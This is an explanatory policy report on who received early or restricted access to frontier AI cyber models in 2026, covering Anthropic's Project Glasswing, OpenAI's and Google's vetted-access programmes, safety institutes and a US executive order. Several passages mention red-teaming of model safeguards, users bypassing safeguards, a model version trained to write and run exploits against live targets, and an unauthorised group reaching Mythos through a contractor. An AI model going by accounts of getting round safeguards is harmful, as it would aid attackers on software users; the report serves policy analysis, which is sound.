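# Pre-release access to frontier AI models and the capacity of regulators to evaluate them

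## What pre-release access is, and which bodies want it

Pre-release access is an outside organisation's use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer makes it generally available. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, gave only roughly 50 organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic worried it would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The organisations were to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's page for the programme, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and eight other outside launch partners, none of them a public authority.

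Many of the authorities responsible for dealing with the risks of such a model could not try it. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model works but had not tested it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest banks to warn them about Mythos, yet the Federal Reserve itself had no access for at least three months, as CNBC found in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests AI models, had already tried Mythos Preview and published its assessment the week after the launch. The model completed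 expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to the summary in CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), though AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to its broader skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it. Ordinary progress in general skills can therefore produce a dangerous capability, even in a model that nobody would class as a weapon from its description.

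A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model, or train it further, without the developer's consent. The Glasswing partners sent requests over the internet to a model whose weights stayed on the servers of Anthropic and three cloud companies. This arrangement lets a developer see how customers use the model and cut off their access.

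Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous inputs or outputs, and controlling who may hold an account. Much of the caution over Mythos comes from doubts about whether safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model with these cyber skills. Such safeguards are difficult to build because defenders and attackers looking for the same flaw type much the same request.

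A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model, the tests it ran and the results. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though it did not release the model generally, so most outsiders could read Anthropic's detailed account of the model's abilities but had no way to check it.

A restricted release makes a model available only to selected organisations, with no general release at the time. It overlaps largely with pre-release access, and the two became distinct only in June 2026, when Anthropic released two successor models. Mythos 5 went to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to make it fit for general use, went to the public. According to Anthropic, as reported by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands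 of hours with Anthropic's own teams attacking those safeguards before the launch. Fable 5's testers had pre-release access in the strict sense, to a product with a launch date, while Mythos 5's users had a restricted release that might never be widened.

### Repair, capability testing and compliance

Organisations seek pre-release access to models for quite different reasons, and people tend to conflate these reasons in public debate.

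*Repair* is the use of a model to find and fix weaknesses in one's own systems. This was the declared purpose of Glasswing, whose partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. An organisation with this aim needs the model at full strength for months, but has no particular need to know what else it can do. It also needs engineers who can keep up with the flaws the model finds; Anthropic now regards checking, disclosing and patching them as the slow part of the work. Public bodies run software too, and can want access for the same reason as a bank or a phone company. Semafor reported in April that the US Treasury was seeking Mythos to look for vulnerabilities.

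*Capability testing* measures what a model could do for somebody with bad intentions, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The ordinary commercial version is poorly suited to this testing because, if it refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns little about whether it could write one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that when evaluators have to wait for the public version, safeguards hide how capable the model is, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few trials for a statistically sound result. The main risk is a false negative, in which the evaluation misses a dangerous capability. Even a correct finding comes too late to affect the decision to release the model if testing begins after release.

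*Compliance checking* means establishing whether the developer has done what the law requires, such as assessing the risks of its model and keeping the weights secure. Running the model is one way to check, but it doesn't help with many legal duties. For example, prompting a model can't show whether the company's servers are secure. A supervisor needs documents, answers from staff and some power to require both. It needs the model mainly to verify claims the developer has made about the model's behaviour.

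When a body needs access depends on its purpose. For repair, the entire benefit comes from getting access early, because the head start over attackers shrinks every week. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Capability testing needs to be finished before the release decision, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, since nobody can recall them. Much compliance work can wait until after release, but a regulator that can only act then may be too late to prevent harm.

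Two episodes from 2026 show how easily defensive access and access for evaluation are confused. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued in April that all relevant institutions should have Mythos in order to avoid "competitive distortions". His argument concerns fairness between firms that want to repair their systems, and it would hold even if every supervisor in Europe already had the model. In the second episode, OpenAI offered access to a new model to the European Commission, its own regulator. According to IAPP, OpenAI's representative George Osborne described the aim as making sure that Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". The offer may have been useful and sincere, but permission to scan one's own code does not by itself bring the special versions,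 technical information or freedom to publish that an independent test depends on.

### Which body wants what

Five kinds of body come up repeatedly in disputes over access. They differ in why they want the model and, at least as much, in what they can do if a developer refuses.

| Kind of body | Examples | Main interest in a model | Hold over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | UK AISI; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Capability testing | Usually none; developers take part by agreement |
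| Legal supervisor | EU AI Office | Compliance, with capability testing as one tool | Can request information, evaluate models and impose sanctions |
| Cyber agency | ENISA (EU); BSI (Germany); National Security Agency (US) | Repair and defence, which call for some capability testing | Generally none |
| Sector supervisor | European Central Bank (ECB); Bank of England | Whether the firms it oversees can cope | Strong over banks, weak or absent over AI developers |
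| Private evaluator | METR; Apollo Research | Capability testing | None beyond its contract |

Safety institutes have the most experience with pre-release testing. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not say how many took place before release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons or intelligence methods that no company could share with its own testers. This access depends on the companies' consent, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the body's newest name, describes them as partners "on a voluntary basis".

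The EU AI Office, by contrast, sits inside the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists evaluations, requests for information and sanctions among the office's powers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in the spring that once those enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed". But the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out, so they may not apply to a model on restricted release.

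Of these bodies, cyber agencies have the interest closest to that of the Glasswing partners. Their job is to warn and protect, and a model that finds flaws by the thousand changes what they must warn about. ENISA, the EU's agency, declined in April to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. By September it had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The US National Security Agency has a further interest, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. For such an agency, a capable model is both a threat to assess and a tool to use, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which purpose an evaluation served.

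Sector supervisors fit the scheme least well. The ECB supervises banks and has no general mandate over AI developers, so in April it began by gathering information about Mythos in order to question bankers on their preparedness, as Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported. In July it wrote to the chief executives of significant euro-area banks and gave them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). The Bank of England is in the same position with British banks. A supervisor needs reliable knowledge of what the model can do in order to judge a bank's plan, but it doesn't strictly need to run the model itself. A central bank could get that knowledge from a safety institute that has tested the model, and many sector supervisors would probably do better to ask for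 that than for access. Central banks also operate their own payment systems, however, and have the same claim as anyone else to a tool for repairing them.

Private evaluators such as METR, a US non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, work at the developer's invitation. Government evaluators do not always get better terms. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and the private group Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025.

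### From Bletchley to the renamed institutes

Government testing of AI models before release began with a voluntary agreement at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had argued before the summit that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the agreement did not specify what access testers would get or for how long. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit to do the testing.

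POLITICO reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not shared their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that many were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common procedures. The American institute was small, with an initial budget of $10 million according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 29 August 2024 it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements turned a general pledge into a working arrangement between named parties, though no law required them.

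In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. In June the American institute became CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept voluntary agreements and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among its tasks, and added the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The US body with the best access to American models is thus instructed to argue against the kind of rules that the EU AI Office enforces, which matters for any European regulator hoping to use CAISI's results.

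Testing continued despite the change of tone. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. An executive order of June 2026 led to a federal framework for voluntary testing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. By the autumn CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's position in government looks less settled. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US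 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### The order of the work

A supervisory body is a public authority that oversees AI developers or the firms that depend on their models. It needs to do five things to evaluate a model before release.

1. Get access, through a legal power, an agreement or the developer's goodwill.
2. Specify the access: which version of the model, with which safeguards removed, how much technical information, and for how many days.
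3. Staff the evaluation with people who can draw out what the model is able to do.
4. Run the tests without letting the model, or what the testers learn from it, cause harm.
5. Report the findings to those who must act on them, independently of the developer.

In practice the order is looser than a numbered list suggests. The Decoder traces Europe's exclusion from Mythos largely to the lack of a European counterpart that could work at Anthropic's technical level, and credits AISI's early access to its staff and its relationships with the companies. On that reading, a body may have to hire testers before any developer gives them a model, and defend the cost of a team that has nothing to test yet. The terms of access also limit everything that follows. A good team with four days and a model that refuses half its questions will find less than an average team with a month and a version without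 safeguards. Readers of an evaluation report cannot tell how much weight a reassuring result deserves unless the report states those terms.

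## How developers choose who gets a model early

In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of disinformation and spam, and then released it in stages. Madhavi Singh writes in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, that the large-scale harms OpenAI had warned of did not follow.

In 2019 OpenAI mainly had to decide when to publish. Since April 2026 developers have had to choose among organisations that all want a model at once, which requires something like an admissions procedure. The developer has to state what early access is for, decide who is eligible, check that applicants can keep the model secure, set the conditions of use, decide who gets access first, and review the list as circumstances change. Most of these steps can be seen in Project Glasswing, though its rules are spread across announcements that Anthropic made between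 April and October.

### Project Glasswing, step by step

At the launch on 7 April, Anthropic said the purpose was to repair partners' "foundational systems", which its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as a very large part of the world's shared attack surface. That purpose explains most of the later choices. The launch terms give partners no way to check Anthropic's claims about the model.

Eligibility at launch depended on the software an organisation looked after. The eleven outside launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them.

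On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more partners, from over 15 countries, and explained more specifically what qualified them. It wrote that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is not a minimum for admission, and Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement who counts as affected. The term could cover anyone from a customer whose password leaks to a patient whose operation is cancelled. The test suits vendors, whose code runs inside many other organisations, and many of the new partners were vendors. Others came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with little representation in the first group.

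NATO and the EU's ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Neither obviously meets a criterion based on code that millions depend on. Anthropic probably considered something else, such as their role in warning others.

Every organisation in the June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not list those requirements. The nearest public guide is what it asks of applicants to the successor scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as updated on 6 October, and nobody should assume that the June list was the same. For the most permissive tier, an organisation must attest that it

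- uses logins that resist phishing, a single sign-on system and company-domain accounts;
- replaces its API keys (the passwords with which software calls the model) at least every seven days;
- controls the devices its staff use, protects them against malware and restricts outbound network traffic;
- carries out background checks.

The applicant declares that these controls are in place. Anthropic verifies the organisation's identity and can use its own software to enforce some rules, such as those on keys. However, its instructions do not mention an inspection.

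Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to cover substantial use during the preview, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and developers bill by the token). Prices have since fallen by more than two thirds, to $8 and $40 for the current model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For most organisations with a security team, approval is now a bigger obstacle than cost. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, so it can see what a user asked.

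Confidentiality caused more trouble than price. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that a non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from telling outsiders about the flaws they found. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that run similar software (full text in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing NDA. It said partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets, and that it had written this into their access agreements (Babu, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a confidentiality clause in an access agreement is as binding as a separate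 NDA.

In mid-May Anthropic told partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which give a software owner time to fix a flaw before others publicise it. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to the letter. But according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, Anthropic had told partners in the days before the letter became public, so the letter's influence is uncertain. The new terms allow a bank in the programme to show its supervisor what Mythos found, but do not require it to.

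Anthropic admitted the largest technology platforms first and the wider infrastructure second. In June it announced that three groups would be next: further essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but the programme had about 200 members in June.

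Developers can meet some of the demand for access without handing over the model itself. On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, its product for scanning and repairing code, and said the model would later be available in partners' defence tools (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

The largest review came on 6 October, when Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers. Defence Access is open to individuals as well as organisations and covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems through authorised attacks. It allows up to 75 users, and Anthropic has been missing its two-week target for decisions because of demand. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and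 covers high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this top tier, while a newcomer must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The organisations that Anthropic picked in the spring have therefore kept an advantage, although the rules are otherwise much more open.

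### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

By contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argued against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers will not wait and criminal groups will use whatever tools they can get. It proposed vetting more people through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, with stricter checks for more powerful or more permissive models. OpenAI planned to extend the scheme to defenders at every level of government and to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, with the financial sector first among the key industries. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often cannot run a frontier model themselves, so OpenAI intended to reach them through security vendors and similar intermediaries.

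The two companies also restricted different things. Anthropic withheld its most capable model, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders on 7 May, was not meant to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In a demonstration on the same page, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines a request for a working exploit of a published flaw. The version for vetted users writes the exploit for a test environment but will not run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber both writes the exploit and runs it against a live target.

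OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully gated. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work, and individuals can apply if they verify their identity and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models and is open only to approved business and enterprise organisations. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and states that a purchase does not guarantee access. OpenAI objected to short access lists in April, but by November it had one for its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which requires further approval on top of Red.

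The OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan of May 2026 applied the same approach to Europe. OpenAI said it would extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies including the AI Office (Quartz, 2026). The AI Office is a regulator, so its inclusion was not based on any code it maintains. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026), from the end of July, mentions work with EU and national cyber agencies, private partners and infrastructure operators, but does not list the AI Office among them.

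Google came later and has drawn its partners partly from its own customers. On 21 July it announced a small, cheap security model that would go only to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders a head start (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). Google had not yet published selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Six weeks later Google opened the Fairwind Program, with a newer version of the model and more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to national cyber authorities and other government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms whose security protects millions of downstream users (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

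Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, limits use to internal security teams, and forbids partners from sharing or reselling access. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs anyone who is not yet a Cloud customer to a page on becoming one.

### The case for selection, and its critics

The main argument for selection is that it gives a head start to the organisations that maintain the most widely used software. Mozilla's experience is good evidence that they can use it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. These figures come from Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

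The same report shows how easily the head start can be lost. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The company said this was because most of the usual 90 days for disclosure had yet to run, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code with a weaker, public Claude model did far better, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities of all kinds in three weeks. This supports giving early access to organisations that own the code and have the staff to repair it. It also weakens the case for exclusivity, because companies were already fixing many vulnerabilities with a model that anyone could buy.

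The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic's explanation was reasonable in May, when the disclosure period was still running, but it would not account for a similar proportion today. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that, in testing by Britain's AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. That result concerns carrying out attacks more than finding flaws, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the model was nothing special.

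Selection is also supposed to prevent leaks, but its record is poor. A small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had earlier obtained from another company to guess the model's location. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays this account from Bloomberg. It also reports that David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and each addition made a leak more likely. He may well be right, but this group seems to have come in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so even strict vetting of partners would not have kept it out. The group had not used the model for attacks, and there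 was no report that it had copied the weights.

Critics of how developers choose early users have a strong point about customers. Three of the eleven outside launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run cloud services through which Anthropic sells Claude. Google's application route is open about the connection. Axios observed that selective access lets the companies limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them as they consider a stock-market listing. Defenders can answer that any ranking of the world's software by importance would put those three companies near the top, regardless of what they had bought or sold, and that Anthropic paid for much of the early use itself. This is a good answer for Amazon, but less convincing for a medium-sized security firm that loses business because a competitor has Mythos and it does not.

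Singh turns that complaint into a legal argument. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and powerful companies that share information but exclude rivals could violate it. Singh's main example is Google, which can use the model to secure its browser while competitors go without. But Mozilla, which makes a competing browser, also had the model, so the example fails for browsers, though it may hold in other markets. The wider sharing that Anthropic allowed in May also eases the worry that information circulates only within a closed group. Singh proposes the modest remedy of asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives a formal view on whether a planned collaboration is lawful. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic.

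An organisation that a developer turns down has little recourse. Under Anthropic's October rules, it can apply again after seven days with better evidence, and the company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant cannot appeal to an outside body. Companies generally choose their customers without offering an appeal, and a slow appeals process would use up the time that early access is meant to gain. Reapplying may be enough for a penetration-testing firm whose paperwork was incomplete, but it doesn't help an applicant whose purpose the criteria leave out.

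A more basic complaint is that an interested party writes the criteria. Both leading companies have partly conceded this. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together the private and public sectors might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. George Osborne of OpenAI said that AI developers alone should not determine what is safe. Yet both companies still decide applications themselves, with US officials involved in Anthropic's top tier. In April this could be defended on practical grounds, because Anthropic knew far more about Mythos than any public authority did, and designing a public procedure would have taken months that defenders needed. That defence has weakened with each expansion, because a company that can process thousands of applications could also apply criteria set by someone else.

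### Three applicants

The criteria matter a great deal to a regulator, as an example shows. Suppose three organisations had applied to Glasswing in June. The first is a cloud provider that runs software behind services used by several hundred million people. The second is a regional bank that has two million customers and buys most of its systems from a vendor. The third is a banking supervisor that oversees banks with 150 million customers between them, but runs little software beyond its office systems and a portal where banks submit reports. The last row of the table assumes controls like those Anthropic published in October.

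| What the programme looks for | Cloud provider | Regional bank | Banking supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical software that it builds or maintains | A great deal | A little | Almost none |
| People an attack on its code could affect | Several hundred million | About two million | Mainly its own staff and the banks that report to it |
| Other organisations that depend on its code | Thousands | Few or none | The banks, for reporting only |
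| Ability to repair what the model finds | High | Limited to its own code | Limited to its own code |
| Ability to meet strict security controls | High | Probably adequate | Probably adequate |

The cloud provider easily gets early access. The bank falls far short of the typical partner, and admitting it would do less good than admitting its vendor, which could fix the system for every bank that uses it. Without access, the bank depends on the vendor's patches and on warnings from larger institutions. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and American Banker notes that smaller banks rely on such partners to pass on what Mythos finds in shared software.

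The supervisor scores lowest, even though its decisions matter to 75 times as many people as the bank's. It has to judge whether the banks' defences are adequate against attackers with such a model, and if it judges wrongly, all 150 million customers are exposed. The Glasswing test counts the people an organisation could endanger through its code, but not those who rely on its judgement of other organisations. A central bank that ran a payment system would score much higher because of that system, but its supervisory work would still add nothing to the score.

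The low score is correct for a repair programme, because a supervisor with Mythos would have repaired almost nothing that the public depends on. It becomes a problem when the same list also determines who can examine the model, as it largely did for European authorities in the spring. Anthropic's mention of safety testers in June left room for such examination, but it suited a technical institute better than a banking supervisor. Even the October rules, which include a route for government red teams, require confirmation that someone with authority over the target systems has approved each test. A supervisor could give that approval for its own reporting portal, but to test what the model could do to a bank's systems, it would normally need the bank's agreement as well as Anthropic's.

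## How the US government came to influence who gets access

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos in April 2026 by its own criteria. By late June, OpenAI was telling the US government which organisations had its newest model, and under Anthropic's October rules, US officials help review applications for the most permissive tier. The government gained this influence without legislation from Congress, through testing agreements, an executive order that disclaims any power to license models, and one abrupt use of export controls.

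### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST presented CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The announced work covered evaluation, research and advice on good practice, but not deciding who else may use a model. The public gained little from the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for openness about the tests and left out some frontier companies.

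The White House was meanwhile preparing a broader order. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump privately signed what BGR describes as a scaled-back version on 2 June.

Under the draft order, the government would reportedly have asked for 90 days of access to a new model. Under the signed order, it asks for up to 30. Anthropic's restricted models came two to three months apart in 2026, so a 90-day review would have lasted about as long as each model remained the newest. Thirty days is still long by the field's standards, given that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

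### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer systems. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3, on access to models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency for civilian cyber defence, 60 days to design a review. They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The president gave the central decisions to other agencies four weeks after NIST had presented CAISI as the industry's main contact.

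The order requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning what the tests contained.

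**Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The NSA has the expertise to decide which models the government should see first, but it is also a likely user of them. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the national security agencies, including the NSA, to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

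Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to start releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it long before the public does. The order sets no minimum period. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order does not let the reviewers demand changes to the model.

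Under the order, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for a trusted partner and no rule for what happens when a developer and the government disagree. Section 2 comes closest to stating who should benefit. It directs CISA to facilitate access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic's first partners were mostly much larger organisations than these.

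Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the government's powers under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so neither a hospital that fails to become a trusted partner nor a developer whose model the government keeps for 40 days could sue under the order.

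On paper, the process leaves the developer in charge. Suppose a company wants to give its partners a new model on 1 March and release it publicly on 1 April. In January, it asks the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government the model as early as 30 January, and the two can agree on the list of partners during February. The company then releases the model publicly on 1 April without asking permission.

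The Congressional Research Service warned early on that the order could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. The law firm Ropes & Gray focused more on the permanent structures, such as benchmarks run by the NSA, that an order "voluntary in form" had created. Its *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release. That overlooks CAISI, which had been testing unreleased models under the same president, but the firm was right that the order would matter more than the word "voluntary" suggested.

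### Export controls and a delayed launch

On 12 June, ten days after the order and well before any framework existed, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the measure as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national. Public chatbots do not normally check their users' nationality, which probably explains why Americans lost access to Fable too. Access had returned by early September, but the episode left a fear that Washington could cut off the most advanced models without warning.

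US government testers were among those who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from a binding measure a few days later. The measure may have been justified, since people often find new ways around safeguards once a model is public, and a government that learned of a serious one would be right to act. But the administration had also been fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without a full public explanation, outsiders could not tell how much the dispute, rather than concern about the safeguards, had influenced the decision.

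The measure's legality also remained unsettled. A commentary quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* predicted that the courts would eventually decide such questions. It suggested that constitutional protection of speech might matter a good deal because the technology is a language model, and raised the question of who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue. An AI company would usually have standing, but it might prefer to negotiate with an administration whose goodwill it needs for its next launch.

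On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, only a few trusted partners would get the model at first, and OpenAI had given officials their names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. These statements appear together in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

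The general launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 12 days, but the order does not mention delaying a general launch. It describes a period of government access before trusted partners receive a model, whereas trusted partners already had GPT-5.6 during the delay. The government also acted before the agencies had finished the framework for handling such cases.

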